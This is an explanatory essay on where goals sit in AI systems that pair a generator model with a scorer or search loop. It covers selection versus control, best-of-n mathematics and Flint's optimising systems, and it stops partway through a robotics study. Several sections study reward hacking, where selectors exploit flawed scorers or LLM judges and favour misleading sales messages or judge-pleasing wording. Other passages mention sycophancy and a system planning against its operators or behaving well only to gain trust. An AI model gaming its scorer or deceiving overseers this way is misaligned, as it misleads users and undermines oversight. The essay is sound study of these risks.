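# Where goals reside when behaviour comes from a model plus search and selection

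## The model, the selector and the loop

Many AI systems combine a trained model that proposes outputs with a procedure that scores the proposals and keeps the best. A chatbot may write several answers and show the user only the one that a second program rates highest. A system that looks for new mathematical constructions may write thousands of programs and throw most of them away. These systems produce results that the model alone would rarely reach, and people describe them as if they were "trying" to find a denser packing or to please the user. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are true of the model, the selection procedure, or the two together. The answer affects where an inspector should look for a dangerous goal and which part an engineer should change after finding one.

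A toy system shows the difficulty. A walker moves around a large grid that has one red square. At each step, a generator picks north, south, east or west with equal probability. The generator takes no input, so its picks don't depend on where the walker or the red square is. Left alone, the walker wanders and reaches the red square only by chance.

Suppose we add a second procedure. At each step, it draws 16 candidate moves from the generator, calculates how far each would leave the walker from the red square, and carries out the one that leaves it nearest, breaking ties at random. Among 16 draws there is nearly always a move in a useful direction, so the walker goes almost straight to the square. If we move the square, the walker turns towards its new position. If the procedure instead picks the move that leaves the walker farthest away, the walker moves away from the square. The generator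 and its probabilities are identical in all three cases. The question is what has the goal of reaching the red square.

One can reply that nothing has the goal, which is fair when the system is only a random number generator and a distance calculation. That reply becomes harder to defend as the parts improve. The structure stays the same if a language model replaces the generator and a program that rates business plans by expected profit replaces the distance calculation.

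### The parts and their names

In real systems the generator is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the results. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a present-day AI model as only the trained weights and the architecture, which specifies how the calculation uses them.

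A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Sampling from the model means drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating until the output is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs on different runs, just as the walker's generator can yield north now and east a moment later. Here, "base model" means the trained network, with fixed weights, that proposes the candidates, whether or not it has been fine-tuned. Engineers often use the term only for a network before any fine-tuning.

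The scorer is the function that gives each candidate a number. The walker's scorer is a distance calculation. In other systems it may be a program that runs tests on computer code, a person, a real outcome such as a sale, or a reward model, which is a second network that predicts how good people would find an output. A system with a reward model has two sets of weights, and "the weights" means those of the base model unless stated otherwise. The selector is the procedure that uses the scorer to decide which candidates to keep. It favours candidates that score well, which may differ from those its designers wanted. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), for example, describes the reward model as a proxy for performance on the task. The loop is the whole system made up of the base model, the selector and any memory or tools that join them.

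Engineers combine these parts in a few common ways. Best-of-n draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score, which is what the walker does at each step with n = 16. Tree search extends several partial outputs, scores them and continues with the promising ones. Evolutionary search gives the better candidates back to the model to work from in the next round. In AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model rewrites the higher-scoring programs, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the new versions. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. An agent program calls a model repeatedly, feeds it observations and notes from earlier calls, and carries out the actions it returns. It doesn't need an explicit scorer, though many include one.

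### Run time and training time

The walker's selector works at run time, choosing among outputs without changing the generator. Removing the selector immediately returns the walker to its old wandering. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, likewise describes run-time scoring as a way to steer a model without modifying its parameters. Training-time selection instead uses the scores to change the weights. Reinforcement learning, for example, makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and this change remains after the scorer is removed.

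We can also train the generator. We give it the positions of the walker and the red square as input, and after each step we raise the probability of the move that the scorer ranked highest. After enough practice in enough positions, the generator picks good moves on the first draw, so the walker still heads for the square if we delete the selector. The trained walker and the selected walker leave much the same tracks across the grid, but only the trained walker is steered by its weights.

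Real systems can be as hard to tell apart from outside. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of run-time methods, cites an experiment with a model that had no training on human preferences. For each answer, the experimenters generated 1,024 samples and used a preference-based reward model to pick the best one. The results were competitive with those of a model trained on such preferences by reinforcement learning.

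Developers also combine selection at run time with selection during training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* notes that run-time algorithms are widely used in the later training of leading models, where the outputs a selector keeps can become training examples. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) describes training the weights to do well under best-of-n, which fits the network to a selector outside it. A base model with fixed weights may therefore reflect selectors that are no longer running.

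### Candidates for the bearer of the goal

The bearer of a goal, an intention or a disposition is the thing to which someone attributes it. The weights are the usual candidate, and in systems built on language models they carry out most of the computation that looks like thinking. They are a natural choice for the trained walker but not a plausible one for the selected walker, because nothing in its generator refers to the red square.

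The selector does refer to the red square, so in that respect it is a better candidate than the model. But it only calculates distances, so it does nothing without moves to rank, and it would rank them the same way if nobody carried them out. Only the whole loop reaches the square. However, it is unclear whether the loop includes the person who wrote the scorer or the user whose request started the run. Even for ordinary software agents, Sun and colleagues list it as unresolved whether an agent's tools belong to the system.

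A goal can also be stored in written text. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) points out that a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent program has to hold its memories outside the model and pass them back in. The main example in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) is a set of simulated townspeople, each run by a program that keeps a file of observations, plans and aims and uses a language model to decide what to do next. One character's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character then visited every resident, invited them, asked what activities people would like and worked the replies into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that the best candidate for the desire is the state of having the right sentence in memory, but they ascribe the desire itself to the agent as a whole. That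 distinction is worth keeping, because a text can record a goal without having any desires.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes another bearer that depends on stored text. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that chatbot users are best understood as talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, one set of weights can support many bearers at once, each with its own set of what he calls quasi-desires.

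While a model runs, something that functions like a goal can exist inside the network as well as in the text. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model with 32 billion parameters 253 task descriptions, each listing two to four small programming jobs in order, and searched for an internal trace of the next job. They found one in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Three tokens before the model began a job, the trace was enough to produce a fitting description of it about nine times in ten. When they transplanted the trace into a run in another programming language, the model carried out the same job there in up to 96 percent of trials.

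But this trace is a temporary product of the weights and the text together, and the network's design does not let it carry such a state forward over a long stretch of output. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading the task description, compares it with the progress visible so far and continues with what remains. When they changed what the heads picked up from the description halfway through a task, the model switched to a different task. Cutting off those 122 heads from the task text did little harm, and performance fell sharply only when the experimenters cut off 250, so the trace was not confined to one place in the network. In this setting the weights supply a general ability to pursue whichever goal the prompt specifies.

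The results of selection can also accumulate in text, such as a prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case in which an automatic procedure revised a production system's prompt and kept the revisions that scored well with a language-model judge. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task. The revised prompt gave the system a lasting tendency to satisfy the judge without any change to the model's weights.

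### Three questions

Much of the dispute over what has the goals comes from treating three questions as one: what causes the behaviour, what predicts it, and what someone should change or blame.

The walker needs both the generator and the selector to make progress. The generator supplies possible moves, and the selector picks the ones that lead toward a destination. Replacing the selector's scorer changes that destination, while a slightly lopsided generator only makes the route a little less direct.

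Predicting behaviour requires much less knowledge. A bystander who has never heard of scorers can predict that the walker will head for the red square and be right almost every time, whether the walker is selected or trained. Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on predictions of this kind. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) compares methods that estimate goals from behaviour with methods that probe a model's internal states, and concludes that neither yields an objective measure. On its account, calling a system goal-directed means reporting how well a certain formal model fits it. That may be right about goal-directedness, but the causes of the behaviour don't depend on the observer. Deleting the selector makes the selected walker wander, whichever formal model the observer prefers.

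Suppose the walker tramples a flowerbed on its way. The fix is to change a line in the scorer rather than retrain the generator, and the complaint goes to whoever wrote the scorer. A Shanghai court decided a more serious question of responsibility in September 2025, in a case that Sun and colleagues describe. Two developers had built a companion app, AlienChat, on another company's language model, and the app regularly produced sexually explicit text. They argued that the ability to produce it was inherent in the model. The court looked instead at their changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that an app gives a model), their safety settings and the design of the app, and convicted them. Even if the developers were right that the model was an indispensable cause, the question before the court was who had shaped the system to behave that way.

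The right place for a remedy may be outside the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, take the example of phishing, where a fraudulent email lures its reader to a harmful web page. The email can be ordinary, and a model asked to write it has no access to the page, so they would put the defence in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. Their essay is mainly about misuse by people, and they grant exceptions. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many interventions belong at the level of the system or its deployment but argues that some belong in the model. The EU's AI Act also separates the two levels, since a model on its own does not count as a system. The European Commission advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, so that both sets of rules apply.

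*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may benefit from behaving well. This is a reason to inspect a system's internals when deciding whether to trust it. But someone who inspected the selected walker's generator would correctly find four equal probabilities and learn nothing about the red square.

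Testing the bare model's behaviour has a similar weakness. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, treats safety as a property of a model working in a particular environment through a particular control program, called a harness or scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models through four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point. The third, which split each question into parts for separate calls and then merged the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

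The experiment shows that a score for the bare weights may be too high or too low for the same weights in use. It does not show that a new goal appeared in the scaffold. The scaffold that did the damage often dropped the multiple-choice options before the question reached the model, and changing the question format alone moved scores by some 5 to 20 points. Across the whole experiment, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent.

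The parts of a system outside the weights are often easier to inspect. In Wahi's comparison, the parameters are available but hard to interpret, whereas an inspector can read a stored prompt line by line and review the candidates that a selector kept and rejected. Predicting a prompt's effects is still much harder than reading it, since changing a few words can alter behaviour a great deal.

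## Selection and control: two kinds of optimisation

Optimising something means making it do well by some measure, such as the length of a route or the temperature of a room. The walker appears to do this in two ways. At each step its selector compares 16 possible moves and keeps the best, and over the whole walk its position closes in on the red square. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that these are different kinds of process and that people make mistakes by using one word for both.

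Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed measuring an optimiser's power by how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities. Demski starts from this measure, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a possibility.

A selection process can construct any option in a space, get direct feedback on how good it is, and then try another. Demski's typical case is simulated annealing, a search method that might try many combinations of network weights in turn and return one. The quality of an option doesn't depend on what the process tried earlier, and only the final output matters. The simplest version is a filter that accepts or rejects options in a single pass, which is roughly what best-of-n does. Demski thinks a single pass has limited power and that repeated passes can be far more powerful, as in natural selection.

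A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, adjusts its fins in flight based on what its sensors detect. Each adjustment affects both how well the flight goes and which later adjustments remain possible, and the missile gets full feedback only on the path it actually flies.

Optimisation is easier to measure in selection than in control. Demski calls it "fairly objective" in the first case and "very subjective" in the second. If a selector returns the best of 1,000 candidate programs, we have all the candidates and their scores, so we can compare its choice with one picked at random. If a missile hits a truck, we have to ask what would have happened if its fins had jammed, or moved at random, or if it had never left the ground, and each comparison gives a different answer. The objective is also uncertain, since "hit the truck" and "hit the hottest thing in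 view" may fit the same flight equally well.

Measuring the power of a search requires someone to define the space of options. David Manheim (2019), in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, points out that any ranking of states depends on how many states there are. A search may examine one region very finely and miss a much better region that a coarser search finds. The coarser search is clearly more powerful, but Manheim doesn't know how to make the measure reflect that. John Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, adds that an objectively defined search space exists only in a model. Evolution, for example, has sampled only a tiny part of the space of DNA sequences, even though it seems natural to say that it searches that space.

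The choice of space matters a great deal when the generator is a language model. A good answer picked by best-of-n is astronomically unlikely among random strings of tokens, but the base model accounts for nearly all of that improbability. The selector's contribution should be measured by how unlikely such an answer is in an ordinary draw from the base model.

### From a bottle cap to a chess program

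Demski was replying to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls a trained model of this kind a mesa-optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser on this definition, because its designers did the optimising and the cap itself runs no search.

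Demski accepts this verdict on bottle caps but thinks the definition also excludes much more capable things. Demski's essay covers five cases. The bottle cap has no real sensors or moving parts and does one job in one predictable way. A thermostat adds feedback by sensing the temperature, comparing it with a setting and switching the heating on or off. Real thermostats store the setting, but we can imagine a device with many sensors and many kinds of correction in which no single part represents the target.

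Plants work like very complicated thermostats, achieving complex results in varied surroundings without an explicit target anywhere. A guided missile is simpler than a plant in most ways, but it can use a model of the world to track its target and a formula to calculate its course. If that is how it works (Demski isn't sure about actual missiles), it represents an objective and reasons about how to reach it, but it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense because it never compares alternatives.

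A chess program adds the search. It is a controller because it has to play each game well and every move counts. But it chooses each move by evaluating many possible moves separately, which is selection. It is the only one of the five that meets the strict definition. Demski thinks things become "agent-like" somewhere before this stage, but doesn't say exactly where.

One of Hubinger's co-authors defended the stricter line in a comment on the essay, arguing that a selector given a very different input will still pick something that scores well, whereas a controller may stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and conceded that the damage comes from behaviour. The two also discussed how much a system can do without search. The co-author suspected that a missile would need some search if it had to choose its own target and dodge countermeasures. But AlphaStar and OpenAI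 Five, two programs that played complex video games well, had no explicit search built in. The two could not say whether those networks had learned to search internally.

The answer matters because a system that plans by search might work out in advance how to turn against its operators. Demski suggests, with caveats, that a controller without search could be severely misaligned, but not through explicit planning of that sort.

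### Each inside the other

The chess program is an example of selection inside a controller, which Demski describes as the best known way to build a powerful controller. Such a system usually has a model of its environment and searches the model for a good plan. It does well as a selector if it finds plans that the model rates highly, and as a controller if it gets results in the real environment, though the model limits how good those results can be.

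The walker can show how selection succeeds while control fails. If a long wall stands between the walker and the red square, and the distance calculation ignores the wall, the selector still correctly chooses the move with the lowest calculated distance each time. The wall blocks that move, so the walker gets stuck without reaching the square.

Wentworth thinks that when people talk about selection and control, they usually have in mind this contrast between a model and the world. In his example, someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They could compare the rocks one at a time on a balance, keeping the best so far. Or they could weigh them all, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same algorithm on the numbers instead of the rocks. The spreadsheet can be reused for other tasks, including ones nobody had thought of when weighing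 the rocks. But it also brings sources of error that the balance avoids, such as a badly calibrated scale or a mix-up over which rock a number belongs to.

The nesting also goes the other way, because people often use a search to produce a controller. Demski's example is a neural network that learns to control a robot inside a physics simulation. The training process can easily try many settings of the weights, but the finished network has to act in the real world, where each movement has real consequences. The trained walker was produced this way. Evolution does something similar without a simulation, through the survival of some organisms and not others.

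Each evaluation in a search uses computing time that can't be recovered, so a good search has to choose well what to try next, and in that respect it is a controller. Some algorithms build a model of where good options are likely to lie. When each evaluation takes enough computing time, it can be worth running a further search inside that model to plan the next trial. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, moves from one setting of the weights to a nearby one that works better. Manheim places it between selection and control because it navigates through the space, but says that in almost all applications it is still selection.

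A system may contain several layers of each kind, so calling the whole system a selector or a controller doesn't specify which layer we mean. The same may be true of people. Richard Ngo suggests in *On Goal-Models* (2026) that our outermost loop is perhaps a control process.

The more recent *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) instead distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions about an outcome from behaviour that was selected because it achieved the outcome, while allowing that most cases are mixtures. The word "selected" can mislead here, because the walker with a run-time selector is guided by predictions, with its scorer calculating where each move would lead. The trained walker may predict nothing and just have habits that training favoured.

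### Three possible criteria

Demski had no formal definition and tried several ways of drawing the line.

One way to distinguish selection from control is by the quality of feedback, which fits the two main examples but fails on others. If evaluating an option takes no resources, a search can check them all and return the best. The more resources each evaluation takes, the fewer options it can check. If an evaluation would take infinite resources, the search must produce one option without checking it, as a controller does. But Demski counts a chess program's search as selection even though it only approximates the quality of a move, because finding the true quality would mean following every possible continuation. And a thermostat is still a controller even with a perfect thermometer.

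Another possible distinction is that in selection, earlier choices don't affect later ones. A chess player who loses a queen has fewer good moves afterwards, while a search that examines a bad option loses only time. The counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Pulling one lever doesn't change what any machine will pay later, so by this criterion the gambler is selecting. But Demski considers this a control problem, because the gambler wins or loses money on every pull and has to weigh trying an uncertain machine against sticking with the best one so far.

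The bandit problem suggests a third criterion, whether an algorithm is offline or online. Only the end result matters for an offline algorithm, so it can perform terribly for a million rounds if it finishes well, whereas every result matters for an online one. Demski notes that reinforcement learning grew out of online problems but that researchers now often use it offline to produce an effective agent, rather than as the agent itself.

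Demski considers the offline criterion the best of the three, but gives evolution as a counterexample because it is "obviously" selection yet looks more like an online process. A commenter on the essay disputed this, arguing that evolution can only modify what already exists, that an organism's fitness depends on earlier results because other organisms make up much of its environment, and that there is no final output. On this account, direct feedback is the only feature on Demski's list that evolution clearly has. If the commenter is right, evolution is a much weaker counterexample, and someone who doesn't share the intuition that it is selection can keep the offline criterion.

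The criterion is useful for AI systems. When a chatbot drafts 16 answers and shows the user one, the other 15 have no effect on anyone. An agent may use the same code to choose among 16 commands, but if it tries them all on a live server and keeps the result it rates highest, the other 15 have also run and may have affected the server.

### Two kinds of analysis

None of the criteria sorts every case, and Demski ends by suggesting that the terms may name two kinds of analysis instead of two kinds of object. Calling something a selection process describes its internal options, trials and evaluations, while calling it a control process describes its effects, whatever happens inside. But we can also study the output of a selection process from outside, as researchers do when they test a trained network on new data, or study a controller from inside, as a decision theorist does when looking for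 its beliefs and plans. A game-playing program needs both kinds of analysis, one for its search through possible moves and one for how it does against an opponent.

Demski's suggestion depends less on the observer than the account in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* does. The observer chooses the analysis, but that choice doesn't change whether a program contains a procedure that scores alternatives.

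In a review in the essay's comments, Adam Shimi preferred to drop the term "control" and speak of internal and external optimisation. Internal optimisation is search, and external optimisation is behaving as a system that optimises something. For the latter, Shimi relied on a definition from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020).

Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and still does so after a disturbance. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program continues from the new number and reaches the same answer. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't qualify because water that is already outside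 has no tendency to go back in.

Flint compares such systems in three respects. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley can recover from a push but can't get past a barrier, while a ball with a robot looking after it may manage both. Duality is how far we can separate the part that optimises from the part that it optimises. It is easy to separate a robot from the vase it is moving, but hard to divide a tree growing to its full height in the same way. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Flipping a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the top of the valley, but no tiny change will make a ball without a robot roll somewhere else.

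Shimi held that every internal optimiser is also an external one. Another commenter objected that this is true only if we redraw the boundary of the system. A search relies on a model, and if the model is wrong, the search may optimise nothing in the environment, as with the walker stuck behind its wall. Shimi replied that the program's own memory still moves reliably towards the best-scoring option. That is true, but then the system that reaches its target is the computer alone, without its surroundings. The commenter also mentioned programs that find an optimum directly by solving an equation. These are hard to fit to Flint's definition because they have no first guess to improve on.

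Flint's essay bears more directly on who or what has a goal. The researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that the question of which part does the optimising generally has no answer. It is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

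The walker's generator is in much the same position as the liver. The walk depends on the generator, but that doesn't make the red square the generator's goal. Flint's answer is about optimising systems in general, though, and the essay does identify the robot as the engine in the vase example. Some systems can be divided into an engine and an object, and for those it is reasonable to ask which part is which. Being an optimising system also doesn't settle whether anything has a goal in a richer sense. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems, and a ball in a valley is presumably not one of them.

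### The walker's two processes

Within a single step, the walker's selector fits Demski's description of selection well. It has a score for each of 16 candidates, the order in which it looks at them doesn't matter, and only the move it keeps has any effect. The one mismatch is that it can't construct a move the generator hasn't offered. If the red square lies due north, about one step in a hundred will have no north among its 16 draws.

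On such a step the walker slips sideways, and over the next few steps it comes back. The selector keeps no record of the slip. The walker recovers because the selector calculates distances from its current position at each step. The loop therefore performs control, since the walker takes one path and each move changes what the next one can achieve. In Flint's terms, the starting states are all the positions on the grid and the target is the red square.

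The trained walker also controls its position, without selection at run time, but it is harder to retarget than the selected walker. Changing one sign in the scorer reverses the selected walker's direction. The trained walker has no equivalent line of code, so an engineer would have to retrain it or find out how its weights encode the direction of travel. In this respect it is more like Flint's tree, where changing the shape of the leaves would mean altering the DNA in every cell at once.

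## Selecting once: what best-of-n adds

Best-of-n is the easiest kind of selection to analyse because the n draws are independent, the scorer acts only once, and its choice does not change the base model.

Suppose a shop's chatbot writes messages to customers, and 1 percent of its drafts are misleading, for example because they imply that an offer ends tonight when it doesn't. The scorer predicts sales, and it rates every misleading draft above every honest one. Best-of-n then sends an honest message only if all n drafts are honest. Each draft is honest with probability 0.99, so the chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. More generally, if the scorer always prefers a behaviour to which the base model gives probability p, best-of-n returns that behaviour with probability

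1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the shop, this is 9.6 percent at n = 10, 63 percent at n = 100 and 99 percent at n = 500. The weights are the same in each case, so an inspector who sampled single drafts from the base model would find a rate of 1 percent whatever the value of n.

The grid walker starts from a much higher probability, p = 25 percent. With 16 draws, the formula gives 99 percent, which is why the walker rarely steps off course.

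When n times p is small, the formula gives roughly n times p, so each extra draw adds about p to the chance. Reaching a 50 percent chance takes about 0.7/p draws, which is 69 for a behaviour with a 1 percent probability and nearly 700,000 for a one-in-a-million behaviour. A selector with 100 draws raises the one-in-a-million chance to about one in ten thousand, which may still matter if the system answers a million people a day.

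Few scorers put one behaviour above everything else. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact result for any ranking without ties. Best-of-n returns an output y with probability F^n − G^n, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. This is the probability that all n draws score no higher than y, minus the probability that they all score strictly lower. The same formula works for a group of outputs that are adjacent in the ranking. For example, a single draw from the base model falls between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the scores one time in ten, but best-of-10 returns such an output less than once in a thousand runs. Selection therefore makes middling behaviour rare as well as making top-scoring behaviour common.

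### How far selection moves the output

Researchers usually measure the total change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, we take the outputs that best-of-n returns, work out how many times more probable each one is under best-of-n than under the base model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence of best-of-n from its base model is at most

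log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 100 this is about 3.6 nats, so a typical returned output is about 37 times as probable as it was before selection. The first term is there because best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable. The second is a correction, because only outputs at the very top of the ranking get the full n-fold increase, and the returned output is usually a little below the top. The bound grows slowly, to only 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

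Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is an upper bound, and they showed how loose it can be. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the scorer prefers one of them. However large n is, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the preferred output can at most double in probability. For the same reason, the walker's choice of move can never diverge by more than log 4, or about 1.39 nats, although the formula already gives 1.84 at n = 16. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the n draws rarely contain a repeat, as is usual with long texts.

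Engineers like a small divergence because it suggests that the base model's abilities have survived, but it is much weaker evidence that the behaviour someone cares about has stayed the same. At that divergence of 3.6 nats, the share of the shop's messages that are misleading rises from 1 percent to 63 percent.

### Was it already in the model?

Best-of-n only returns outputs that the base model wrote, so it can't return anything to which the base model gives zero probability. This doesn't by itself show that any goal the selected system pursues was already in the model.

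The premise is true but excludes very little. As Wahi points out, a language model's last step gives every permitted token a nonzero probability, so every finite sequence of permitted tokens has a nonzero probability too. The same is true of a program that picks tokens at random. If a nonzero probability were enough for a goal to be in a generator, the random program would contain every goal anyone could write down.

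The size of the probability is more informative. A random program would almost never produce a fluent message about an offer that ends tonight, while the shop's model produces one in every hundred drafts. The difference comes from what the weights encode about language, customers and deadlines, so the ability to mislead is in the model. The preference for misleading is harder to attribute to the model. With the same weights and a scorer that ranks misleading drafts last, the shop would send a misleading message only once in 10,000 times, even if it generated just two drafts each time.

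The model itself may still be at fault. Its 1 percent might be scattered slips, or the network might reliably mislead one kind of customer and be honest with all the others. The formula takes p as given and gives the same result in both cases when we average over similar prompts and over slips, so we have to study the base model itself to find out which it is.

### The Outcome Pump

As n grows, 1 − (1 − p)^n approaches 1 for any p above zero. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that amounts to this limit. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If someone sets it to require heads and flips a coin, they see heads. The device has a sensor, a condition and a reset, but it isn't sentient and does no planning.

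In the story, a man in a wheelchair wants to get his mother out of a burning building. He can't give the pump instructions in English, so he gives it a photograph of her and sets it to make a reset less likely the farther she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. When he changes the setting to rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

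Yudkowsky wanted to show how much of human morality a wish would have to include to be safe. In a note added in 2024, he stresses that the example isn't about an AI and that the argument doesn't concern what an AI could understand. But the pump is also a clear case of selection without a mind, even though an onlooker who saw only the results would suspect a cunning and malicious planner. The "base model" is ordinary physics, which contains no goal concerning the mother, and only the distance function that her son typed in refers to her.

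The disaster is less inevitable than the story makes it look, because the outcome depends on both how hard the device pushes and what it measures. A pump with a plain condition, such as "she is outside the building", doesn't favour strange or cruel solutions. It leaves the relative probabilities of all the acceptable futures unchanged, so if firefighters were ten times likelier than an explosion to get her out, they remain ten times likelier. The son's setting is worse because it gives extra weight to distance, and a gas explosion moves people farther than most rescuers do.

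If the requested outcome is too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before the outcome occurs, because a breakdown is more probable. A real scorer can fail in a similar way, by giving a bad output a high score. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, and a false proof that the checker accepts once in 10,000. About 99 in 100 of the proofs that pass will then be false. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of finding a correct proof is 0.1 percent, while the chance of finding a false one that the checker accepts is nearly 10 percent.

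### When more candidates make the result worse

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a fault in the scorer instead of doing the intended task. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies it in selection methods that don't change the model's weights. The paper compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item most. A scorer overrates some outputs and underrates others, so picking the output with the highest score favours those it overrates.

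We can see this by supposing that another 1 percent of the shop's drafts are unusually helpful and that the scorer ranks them just below the misleading ones.

| Drafts (n) | Helpful message sent | Misleading message sent | Ordinary message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 9.6% | 81.7% |
| 69 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% | under 0.1% |

If a misleading message is useless but harmless, customers do better as the number of drafts rises to 69, then worse as it rises further. If it does as much harm as a helpful message does good, every extra draft leaves them worse off, even though the scorer and base model are the same.

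Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average true quality of a best-of-n output changes direction at most once as n rises. It can therefore improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They define only the rise followed by a fall as reward hacking, and they call the turning point the hacking threshold. In their worked example, true quality is highest for outputs at about the 92nd percentile of the scores and drops to zero at the very top. By their formula, average quality is 0.19 with one draw, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13, and falls to 0.27 with 100, while the average score keeps rising.

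They also looked for the threshold in real models. They used 12,600 responses from a small language model to each of 1,000 prompts, and treated the scores of an established reward model, trained on human preferences, as true quality. They then trained much smaller reward models on those scores, in some runs after corrupting a quarter of the labels, and used them as scorers for 800 of the prompts. As more responses were drawn, true quality rose and then fell in a number of runs, and the effect was stronger with corrupted labels and with less training data. In other runs it fell from the first extra draw, and in a few it fell and later recovered. Because the established reward model is itself imperfect, these results show how far two scorers diverge, not directly what people would have preferred.

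The corruption rate is realistic: in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) note that human annotators disagree at about that rate. They also cite an earlier experiment in which best-of-n with such noise got worse beyond 16 draws.

Answers to arithmetic problems are either right or wrong, which removes the doubt about what counts as true. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave a small Llama model school-level word problems and used a learned reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 draws. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent, so with enough draws the selector was rejecting nearly every correct answer the base model produced.

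Their remedy changes the scorer, not the base model. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the score as a penalty. Accuracy on the word problems then peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at 512 draws. On the harder tasks, combining the penalty with the original score helped less. They got their best results there by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer, so the base model was already producing good answers.

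### Robots with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) separates the effect of n from the effect of the scorer's errors in a robot study. The robot used a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movement. A physics simulator predicted what each sequence would do over the next five steps, and the scorer added up predicted progress and safety. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then chose again. The experimenters ran 60 simulated tasks ten times each, first with an accurate simulator and then with three deliberate errors: noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, and an arm that responded too strongly.

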